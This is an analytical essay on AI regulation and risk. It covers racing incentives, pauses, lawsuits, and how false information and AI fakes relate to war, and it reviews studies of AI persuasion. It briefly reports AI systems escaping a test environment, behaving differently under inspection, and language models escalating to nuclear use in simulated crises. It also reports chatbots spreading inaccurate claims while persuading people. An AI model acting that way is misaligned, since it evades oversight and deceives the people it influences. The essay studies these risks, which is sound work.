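If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for rushing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both rush and get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had been careful.

Suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on anyone who rushes. Rushing then brings 4 − 2 = 2 against a careful rival, which is worse than the 3 for care, and 2 − 2 = 0 against a rushing rival, which is worse than 1. Care is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both developers get 3 and neither pays the penalty. A developer could therefore sincerely ask a government to threaten it with such a penalty. Senior employees of several leading AI companies made a similar request in July 2026, when they acknowledged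 "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

Any penalty above 1 would work, provided the developers expect to face it. If the regulator catches only 40% of those who rush, a penalty of 2 averages out to 0.8, and both developers go back to rushing.

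The penalty must also apply to every competitor. If B is in a country that does not impose it, A will be careful and B will rush. A then gets 1, which is less than it got without regulation, and one developer still rushes. Musk had dismissed the threat that companies would move to China, but the problem remains even if none do, because Chinese rivals are already there. Amodei's answer, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That may be true for now, but the United States could use up its lead.

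The game also assumes that the developers choose only once. If they met repeatedly and could see each other's choices, each could stay careful until the other rushed, and then rush from then on. Rushing first would gain a developer 1 immediately and lose it 1 in every later round, so care could last without a regulator if each round mattered to the developers at least half as much as the one before. Some rival firms keep informal bargains this way. The approach suits AI badly because outsiders cannot easily tell who is rushing, and whoever reaches superintelligence first may not need another round.

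The most doubtful assumption is that a developer prefers winning by rushing (4) to being careful together (3). A developer that thought rushing might well kill everybody, including itself, would presumably rate it below 3. If both did, neither would want to break a bargain it trusted the other to keep, and voluntary promises would be much more useful. The table also includes only the developers. The public bears the externality, so it may need developers to take more care than they would choose even if they cooperated perfectly.

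### How voluntary restraint has fared

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Its critics were still citing the decision in November, when *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on their campaign. The company has argued that a pause by one lab would achieve little. In words that Downes quotes at second hand, such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Developer A reasons the same way when it expects B to rush. The argument may be correct, but if so, the commitments were never worth much, because the company made them during a race and withdrew them while the race was still on.

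OpenAI has done rather better than the game predicts. In August 2026 it paused some of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) links the pause to the unreleased model that had escaped its test environment. 刘 notes that OpenAI paused while investors were complaining that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. In late September, as reports of AI agents going rogue mounted, OpenAI announced that it had paused training its latest models (The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, 2026).

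So a company can slow down alone and survive. But the August pause followed a public accident and covered only part of the work, and OpenAI decided when enough had changed to resume. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said new models would still arrive soon. One of them was Astra, which OpenAI thought might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. The company had launched it by 11 September. Some readers of the August announcement asked how anyone outside could check that the safeguards were finished. Others suspected marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders could not easily disprove these suspicions, and any voluntary pause, even an honest one, has the same problem.

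The companies then tried to solve the problem together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Musk was among those who agreed. This is some evidence that the heads of these companies would now rather be careful together than win by rushing, although agreeing in public is easy.

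Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company. They argued that an agreement between competitors to slow down broke antitrust law and gave subscribers less for their money. They did not object to any company slowing down by itself, which, according to the game, companies will be reluctant to do. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they might use it to collude. His concern is reasonable, because a private agreement to slow down can look much like one to restrict supply from outside. A public rule would remove that ambiguity, but President Trump also rejected the calls for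 regulation.

By November, trust in Anthropic, the AI company best known for safety, had declined. On the 18th, shortly before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories, who agree on little else, include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part in the 2023 survey, also signed.

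The statement is an accusation, and the people who signed it vary widely in expertise. Some work for competitors or run campaigns for a pause. It also accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", so people could sign it without wanting new laws. Still, a promise restrains a race only if rivals and the public believe it, and many well-informed people no longer believe this one.

### Asking a court to stop development

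On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking an order to stop further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Unlike plaintiffs in an ordinary liability claim, they want the court to prevent future harm as well as respond to past incidents, so they are in effect asking a judge to act as a regulator.

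They rely on California's law against unfair business practices, and also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- getting AI systems to improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
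- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Much of the complaint's evidence comes from the defendants. It quotes Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites warnings from Musk, who had asked the governors for a regulator and whose own company is being sued. These quotations show that the executives knew of the danger, or at least talked about it, but not how large it is. No court had ruled on the case when it was reported.

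The plaintiffs went to court partly because they had no other way to restrain the companies. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Congress had not regulated the technology and that Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves, though he has said he is open to more guardrails. In September Florida also asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and in October eight states sued to stop the company from building self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

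The San Francisco court could issue an order before a catastrophe, whereas ordinary damages come only after harm. But the order would bind only the five defendants, so in the terms of the game, other competitors would face no penalty. OpenAI made a similar complaint about Florida's case when it asked for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". The judge would also have to decide which research counts as dangerous and then keep checking that the defendants comply, without a staff of engineers. Courts are good at deciding whether somebody broke a rule, but here the plaintiffs are asking the court to derive the rule from a statute about unfair competition.

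### Approval before use in aviation and medicine

Musk's preferred model was the Federal Aviation Administration. An American airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the agency has certified the design. Similarly, a company must persuade the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States. In both industries the company has to produce the evidence, and no competitor can get ahead by skipping the tests.

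These systems show that approval before use can coexist with large and inventive industries, but not that governments can introduce it before a disaster. The approval systems that Musk admired were themselves introduced in response to disasters, the pattern he warned against. Congress, for example, first required drug makers to show that new medicines were safe in 1938, after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent had killed about a hundred people.

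The comparison fails in more important ways. AI inspectors lack the century of crashes that taught aircraft inspectors roughly what to look for, and AI models, unlike aircraft, sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being inspected. Developers also update their models constantly and users find new purposes for them, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. If thieves copy a model, nobody can recall it the way a manufacturer recalls a bad batch of pills.

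Approval before sale might also come too late, since the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test. Clinical trials are a better comparison, because a drug company must apply to the regulator before it first tests a drug on people. An AI regulator that worked the same way would have to look at training and internal use as well as release.

Even good regulators make mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving part of the checking to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, before the agency grounded the type. Boeing then corrected the design. An AI regulator could make the same mistake, but if Musk is right about the scale of the risk, it might be unable to correct the mistake afterwards.

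### The precautionary principle

People who want early rules often appeal to the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a moderate form of it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger form, which Musk's proposed regulator would have applied, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

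The best-known objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that it forbids everything, including precaution. Slowing AI down has dangers too. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a year's delay would lead to a great many deaths, which are also irreversible. The strong form requires a government to avoid every serious and irreversible harm, so it doesn't help the government choose between the harms of AI and the harms of delay.

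The moderate form survives this objection because it requires a government to consider what would be lost by taking a precaution. Some people would die waiting for a delayed cure, but humanity would recover and the cure would still come, whereas an existential catastrophe would leave no later generation to benefit. This difference justifies giving the catastrophe extra weight, but not unlimited weight. Otherwise, any imagined catastrophe, however improbable, would justify any rule. The danger has to be credible, as many of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought this one was. The precaution also has to reduce the danger, which nobody can judge until someone proposes a specific rule.

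### Ducey's objection at full strength

There is a serious argument behind Ducey's remark about natural gas. A frightening description of a new technology mentions only the hazard, because nobody has yet seen the benefits or invented cheap remedies. A legislature that acts on the description alone will probably ban too much, and may still miss the real danger. Nobody will notice that it banned too much, because people do not miss a technology they never had. On this view, ignorance is a reason to wait even when the stakes are high, because a badly informed rule can fail to prevent the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

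The history of natural gas partly supports Ducey. Governments did not ban the odourless gas, and the remedy was simply for companies to add a smell to it. But Texas made this compulsory only after March 1937, when a leak that nobody had smelled blew up a school in New London and killed about 300 people, most of them children. Texas could learn from that explosion because almost everyone in the state survived it. Ducey's argument for learning before regulating is sound whenever people can survive the lessons, but Musk claims that they might not survive one of the lessons from AI.

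Legislators also know more than they did in 2017, because the Hugging Face incident exposed specific failures, such as poor monitoring of dangerous tests. They do not know how to make a superintelligence safe, and a law written as if they did would deserve Ducey's scorn. But they could require developers to monitor dangerous tests without that knowledge, just as Texas required gas to have a smell without a complete theory of explosions.

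## Tracing how false information could start a war

Musk's claim about war is the easiest of his four to test against history, because people tried to start wars with lies long before computers existed. Starting a war with a lie takes six steps.

1. Somebody, or some AI system, fabricates a message.
2. The message appears authentic.
3. It reaches a public or a decision-maker.
4. They believe it, often because they have little time to check.
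5. Somebody responds with force.
6. Nobody corrects the mistake before the fighting grows into a war.

The lie fails if any one of these steps fails, which helps the defenders, but a liar can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through all six steps, 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance would probably be lower, since people who have just seen through one fake look harder at the next. Still, anything that makes it easier to make many attempts matters, even if each one is very unlikely to work.

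### The airliner, step by step

In Musk's example, an AI sends a passenger jet over a war zone and tells one side that the jet is an enemy aircraft. Most of the steps depend on hacking or human error, and very little on persuasion.

| Step | What happens | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The AI writes a one-line tip | Almost nothing |
| Authenticity | A real aircraft appears on the radar | Hacking the airline's route server |
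| Delivery | The tip reaches a missile crew | A phone number or radio channel, perhaps from another hack |
| Belief | The crew takes the airliner for a warplane | A little persuasion and a human error |
| Force | The crew fires | Human error, with no second check |
| No correction | Governments go to war over the deaths | A political decision |

The missile crew would believe the anonymous tip mainly because the hack puts an aircraft on its radar. Without the aircraft, the crew would have little reason to believe it. Making AI less eloquent would therefore do very little to prevent this disaster. Better security for airline computers would help more, and so would closing the airspace over wars. No hack was needed in 2014, because Ukraine had closed its eastern airspace only up to 32,000 feet and the Malaysian airliner was flying legally at 33,000.

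Crews can also make this mistake without AI. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing 176 people. An American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290, and a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean one in 1983, killing 269. The missile over Ukraine killed 298. In all four cases the people who fired had apparently mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft or missile, and none led to a new war between states.

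The last step, from the downed airliner to war, is the least convincing part of Musk's example. The crew has minutes to decide, but the governments have days and would soon learn that the aircraft was civilian. War would follow only if they still chose it. A lie could get an airliner shot down without any government wanting it, but it probably could not start a war unless at least one government was already close to starting one.

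### Five false reports

To judge past cases, we need to separate causes from pretexts. A false report causes an action if the people who act believe it and would not have acted without it. It is a pretext if they already wanted to act and it gave them an excuse.

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, the American news agency, and announced that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Traders believed it, and trading programs that react to headlines responded as if it were true. American share prices fell by about 1%, briefly erasing some $136 billion in market value, and recovered within minutes after the agency and the White House denied the story. The false tweet clearly caused the fall, but no armed forces acted on it.

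In December 2016 a website published a fake story in which Israel threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if Pakistan sent troops to Syria. The story attributed the threat to a defence minister who had left office seven months earlier. Pakistan's own defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed it and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan "is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, notes that Asif deleted the tweet but warns that a similar incident during a nuclear standoff could be disastrous. The fake story caused Asif's warning, since he had no other reason to issue it. It is alarming that a minister in charge of a nuclear-armed military did not check a story that was so easy to check, though he only sent a tweet and moved no weapons.

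The other three cases had much worse results. In July 1870 the French ambassador approached King Wilhelm of Prussia at the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise that no relative of his would ever again seek the Spanish throne. The king politely refused. Otto von Bismarck, who ran the Prussian government, shortened the telegram about the conversation so that the king seemed to have snubbed the ambassador, and gave it to the press. Bismarck had not invented anything, but the impression was false. The French public believed it and was furious, and France declared war six days after the conversation. French ministers had less excuse for believing it, because their ambassador's reports described no insult. Several of them, like Bismarck, already wanted a confrontation. The telegram probably contributed to the war starting when it did, because it made backing down humiliating for France, but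 both governments also used it as a pretext.

On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them. North Vietnamese boats had attacked two days earlier, but almost certainly did not that night. The report was an honest mistake by crews who had misread their radar and sonar in bad weather. The officer in charge soon cabled his doubts and advised a complete evaluation before any further action, but President Johnson ordered air strikes that same night. Three days later Congress, which believed the report, authorised him to use force in the region, with only two senators voting against. The false report probably caused the air strikes, but it was mainly a pretext for the larger war, because Johnson's officials had drafted a similar resolution months before.

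In May 2017 hackers broke into the Qatar News Agency and published invented remarks in which Qatar's ruler praised Iran and Hamas. Qatar denied them within hours, but Saudi and Emirati broadcasters kept reporting them as genuine. Less than two weeks later, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar and imposed a blockade, which lasted until January 2021 but did not lead to war. Many viewers may have believed the remarks, but the four governments probably used them only as a pretext. They had quarrelled with Qatar for years, and American officials later told the Washington Post that the Emirates had arranged the hack, which the Emirates denied.

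Evidence against the false report was available within days in all five cases, and usually within hours. The evidence was effective when nobody powerful had a use for the false report. In 1870, 1964 and 2017, at least one government preferred the false report or was in too much of a hurry to wait for the correction.

Some larger wars fit the same pattern. Forged documents about uranium from Niger were part of the American case against Iraq. UN nuclear inspectors identified them as fakes on 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion began. In 2021 Vladimir Putin said that talk of Ukraine joining NATO posed an imminent danger to Russia. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, considers this false and says Putin used it to justify the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

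A false pretext may still make a war possible even if it doesn't change the leader's mind, because a government needs people who are willing to fight. Scimex's *When leaders frame aggression in conflicts as defence* describes research on 261 manifestos from real conflicts, in which leaders frequently presented attacks as defence. Two groups of people, one of 252 and one of 312, were easily misled by this framing. So was ChatGPT, which the researchers queried 2,162 times.

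### Fakes in the wars of 2025 and 2026

AI fakes have circulated during at least one crisis between nuclear powers. India and Pakistan had already come close to war in 2019, after a bomber killed Indian police in Kashmir. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that a video from Iraq was shared as footage of the attack, and that false images fuelled calls for retaliation. India then bombed a target inside Pakistan, which shot down an Indian fighter. Experts thought fake news had helped bring the two countries close to war.

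In 2025 the weapons and the fakes were both more advanced. Gunmen attacked the tourist town of Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April, and from 7 to 10 May India and Pakistan fired missiles and drones at each other's military sites. The fighting was more severe than the 2019 confrontation, according to South Asian Voices. Khan (2025), in *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink*, calls the propaganda strategic and blames mainstream news outlets as well as social media. Raqib Hameed Naik, who had compiled a database of hundreds of misleading posts, told ABC News that people used them mainly to invent military successes and to feed nationalists who were "baying for war". Even the Indian government began issuing corrections, but several outlets ignored them, according to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*.

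In both crises, people had already died before the fakes appeared. The fakes may have made it harder for either government to stop, but the fighting in 2025 ended after four days, and nobody has shown that it would have been shorter without the fakes.

In Ukraine, Russian soldiers have used AI to fake victories. Bern (2026), in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, found that Russian sources increasingly relied on AI-made or AI-altered videos to claim ground Russia had not seized. By November the Institute for the Study of War had identified 35 such videos, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. In one, a soldier waves a flag from a ruined building in Dobropillya, in eastern Ukraine, until the flag suddenly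 jumps to the other side of its pole. Ukrainian troops were still defending the town nearly three weeks after Putin announced its capture.

Many of the fakes are crude. In a clip from July, an enormous soldier with a Russian flag appears outside the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz and abruptly vanishes. Russia's defence ministry claimed the village a week later, while Ukraine said Russian forces were still 10 km away. The faking seems to come from individual units under pressure for results, not from a central plan, though the ministry has reposted several of the clips. The faking has continued despite the publicity. Katola (2026), in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI*, reports another doctored clip, posted on 15 November, that credits a unit already suspected of making fakes.

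These reports also mislead Russia's own leaders. A source told the Financial Times that a claimed capture is reported from colonel to general to the General Staff and then to Putin, and that commanders write their next orders as if their troops held the ground. Officers could pass false reports upwards without AI, and Russian soldiers also slip into villages in pairs just to film themselves with a flag, but AI adds an easy way to produce supporting evidence. Musk imagined an outsider deceiving decision-makers, but in Russia their own subordinates do it.

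In the dispute over a school in Iran, by contrast, people called genuine evidence fake. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. Iran's foreign minister then posted a photograph of rows of small graves, and some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called it AI-generated. Investigators later confirmed that it was authentic. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) argues that AI gives every side in a war an excuse to dismiss documented evidence.

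During the attacks on Iran in June 2025, AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated alongside real ones. Some Iranians doubted that the strikes were killing civilians until they saw the results for themselves. This fits an earlier study of the air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq, *Seeing is disbelieving*, which found that people close to the events are better at recognising wartime lies. The people who decide whether to start or widen a war usually lack this advantage because they are in a distant capital.

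The Minab dispute matters for the sixth step because a leader can stop a war with a true correction only if people believe it. If every photograph and recording might be fake, a government that wants to fight can ignore the real ones. But the bombing of Iran had begun before anyone argued about the photograph, just as Russia had invaded Ukraine years before its soldiers began using AI to fake victories. No AI fake on record has started a war. Among the older cases, the Ems telegram came closest, and its effect depended on two governments being willing to fight.

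### Experiments with people

Experiments can test single steps of the process, though nobody can run one on a real war. Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian (2026), in *The causes and consequences of public misperceptions*, showed false Russian claims about the invasion of Ukraine to randomly chosen Americans, first on the day it began and again two years later. Some of the claims reduced support for sanctions and for military aid to Ukraine, and the most emotional ones were especially likely to do so. Lies that make people less willing to act against an aggressor can also make a war more likely, if the aggressor expects that reluctance. Fact-checking may not undo the damage, because *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* found that people who accepted a correction did not change their views of the war.

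Leaders are harder to study than the public. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear-armed state in a mild crisis and a severe one. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system was vulnerable to hacking, some received a way to hack the enemy's, and the rest had both or neither.

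In their war games, Schneider and colleagues found that fear of losing control of weapons gave teams no immediate incentive to strike first, though many scholars had expected it to. Teams that could hack the enemy were more dangerous, because they grew overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. Frightened teams created a slower danger when they handed launch authority to junior commanders or automatic systems. War games are more immersive than questionnaires, but nobody dies if the players are wrong, and real leaders may be more cautious or more desperate.

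*Algorithmic Stability*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes crisis games held in early 2023 for players with at least ten years' experience in national security. Randomly varying what the players knew about a rival's military AI had no observable effect on their strategy. Neither set of games was designed to test how leaders respond to a convincing forgery, so the experiments provide the least evidence about the step that Musk's claim most depends on.

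### Language models in charge of governments

Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models. This tests a different danger from the one Musk described, because the AI itself receives doubtful information and has to respond.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put eight imaginary nations under the control of one model at a time. Over 14 simulated days, each nation could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting situations, including a neutral one without any conflict. All five models escalated, sometimes very suddenly, and built up their armed forces. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's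 use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in around 0.2% of theirs, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did.

These models are now outdated, and Rivera and colleagues offered the study only as a proof of concept. Newer models reason much better but do not seem reliably more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated 21 nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without knowing what the other side would do. The action did not have to match the announced intention. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them.

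The accidents in Payne's games are the part of the design most relevant to false information. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended, so its opponent had to respond to false information about its intentions. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of those cases an accident had raised its choice to that level, though GPT-5.2 had already escalated very far by itself. Some models tried to take advantage of their accidents. GPT-5.2 once reasoned that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

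Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 far more willing to use nuclear weapons as time ran out. As a result, it won 75% of its games with a deadline and none of those without one. Payne admits that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison for the 95% figure. It asked eight models for single recommendations in 151 scenarios written by experts. Varying the countries and wording, and asking each question five times, produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, and nearly all of those choices were threats. The model that recommended nuclear use most often did so in 1.9% of its answers.

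The two figures measure different things, since a game contains many decisions and one nuclear strike is enough to count. Payne's models also had an opponent to beat. But the gap suggests that the test's design strongly affects the result. The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five repetitions for only 43% of the escalation questions. Jensen and colleagues mention another study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. We should also be careful with the reasons that models give for their choices, because, as War on the Rocks points out, these can be inconsistent and false.

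Payne calls these scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says nobody proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of such decisions. The more realistic worry is that a model will summarise the intelligence or draw up the options. If the model were given a forged report, the human making the decision might never see the report itself. The models' unstable answers are a good reason not to rely on one for this work, whether or not its average answer is warlike.

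### The objection that leaders seldom fight by mistake

Many historians would find it naive to think that a forgery could start a war. Leaders have ambassadors, satellites, spies and direct telephone lines to their rivals, and they know that enemies lie. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that governments go to war because they expect to gain more by fighting than by staying at peace, not by accident. On this view, a fake video would rarely change that calculation.

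The record mostly supports this, including the four airliners, the five false reports and an incident on 9 November 1979. That day, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. A forger would have had to falsify the data from all of those sensors at once.

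The objection is weaker when there is no time to use the other channels. In *Retweets to Midnight*, Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas ask what would have happened if the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had taken place in the age of social media. President Kennedy deliberated in secret for most of a week before he told the public about the Soviet missiles, and they doubt that he would have days to do so today. An essay excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2026) adds that AI fakes can overload analysts with plausible false leads, even if no single fake convinces anybody. That would slow the other channels just when leaders need them. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured the effect in a real crisis.

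The objection also concerns leaders, but leaders do not make every decision to fire. The Iranian crew in 2020 had only seconds to decide and could not reach its commanders. A forgery aimed at people in that position is most likely to cause deaths, which a government that wants a war could then use to justify one.

Blainey thought that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about which of them is stronger. If so, the most dangerous false information may be whatever makes a leader overestimate his own army, and a forged enemy attack may matter less. The Russian videos belong to a system in which Putin is told he is winning, and overconfidence was also the main danger in the war game that Schneider and colleagues ran. Unlike a forged attack, which has to survive a few frantic minutes of checking, false reports of his army's strength can mislead a leader for years if nobody wants to give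 him the bad news.

### From a war to the end of civilisation

A war that began with a lie would threaten civilisation only if it involved countries with nuclear weapons and one of them used those weapons. The other side would then have to retaliate, and the exchange would have to grow until it damaged the whole world. Finally, the survivors would have to be unable to rebuild.

Nuclear-armed countries have fought each other directly several times, as China and the Soviet Union did on their border in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999 and 2025. Neither side used a nuclear weapon in any of these conflicts. This is encouraging, but there have been only a few such conflicts, and none threatened either state's survival.

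In a large nuclear war, most of the deaths might come from hunger, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Other researchers expect much less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere. Even under the higher estimate, roughly three billion people would survive, and nobody knows whether they could recover.

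A lie is most likely to lead to nuclear war if it can imitate an attack and if few people check the warning before a launch. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and much less between India and Pakistan, which leaves little time to check. Governments can make this danger worse while trying to protect themselves. In Schneider and colleagues' game, frightened teams sometimes handed the launch decision to junior commanders or machines so that a hacked headquarters could not prevent them from firing back. A real government that automated the decision would remove the kind of officers who caught the mistake in 1979.

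## Measuring what AI adds to manipulation

People have always lied and forged documents to change what others believe. Bismarck, for example, enraged France with a shortened telegram. AI therefore matters here only if it improves on the old methods. It might persuade more people per message, cost less, produce more messages, fit each message to its reader, or run many false accounts that act together. Researchers have measured some of these effects much better than others. In most experiments they count every change of mind, including those that come from accurate reasons, so the results cover more than manipulation.

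### Persuasiveness

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for one side of a political issue from a set of 707. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that typically lasted nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinion by about 12 points and Grok-3 by about 9. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same kind of model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

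Voters choosing a president changed their views much less. Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 or 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that rise remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). When the topic was a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. Opinions about a long-standing enemy probably resemble opinions about Trump more than opinions about psychedelics, so the smaller effect may better indicate how far a chatbot could turn a public towards war.

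Even 2 or 3 points is a lot in politics. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts the vote by less than one percentage point. But that figure comes from real campaigns, where people ignore most advertisements. A fairer test shows both kinds of persuasion to the same sort of paid volunteer.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested 10,417 people and found that two Claude models were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. Newer models did better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of them on 19,145 people. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper tuition at state colleges, four models raised support by an average of 20 percentage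 points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. This suggests that AI became more persuasive than campaign advertisements within about a year, though the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words and the advertisement lasted a minute at most.

A developer can make a model more persuasive without having a frontier model. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. By comparison, they estimated that training a model with ten times the computing power adds 1.6 points.

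### Facts and false claims

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to concentrate on information, the average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, which human campaigners recommend, did less well.

Many of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate. The researchers used AI to check 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. They also compared a sample of the ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Instructing the March 2025 GPT-4o to use information cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every persuasive setting switched on would move opinion by 16 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

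The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Presumably a model that must produce 25 supporting facts in nine minutes runs short of true ones. An operator who asks only for persuasion may therefore get deception as well.

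The importance of facts to AI persuasion is less settled than it seemed in 2025. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the same instruction to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11.

### Personal targeting

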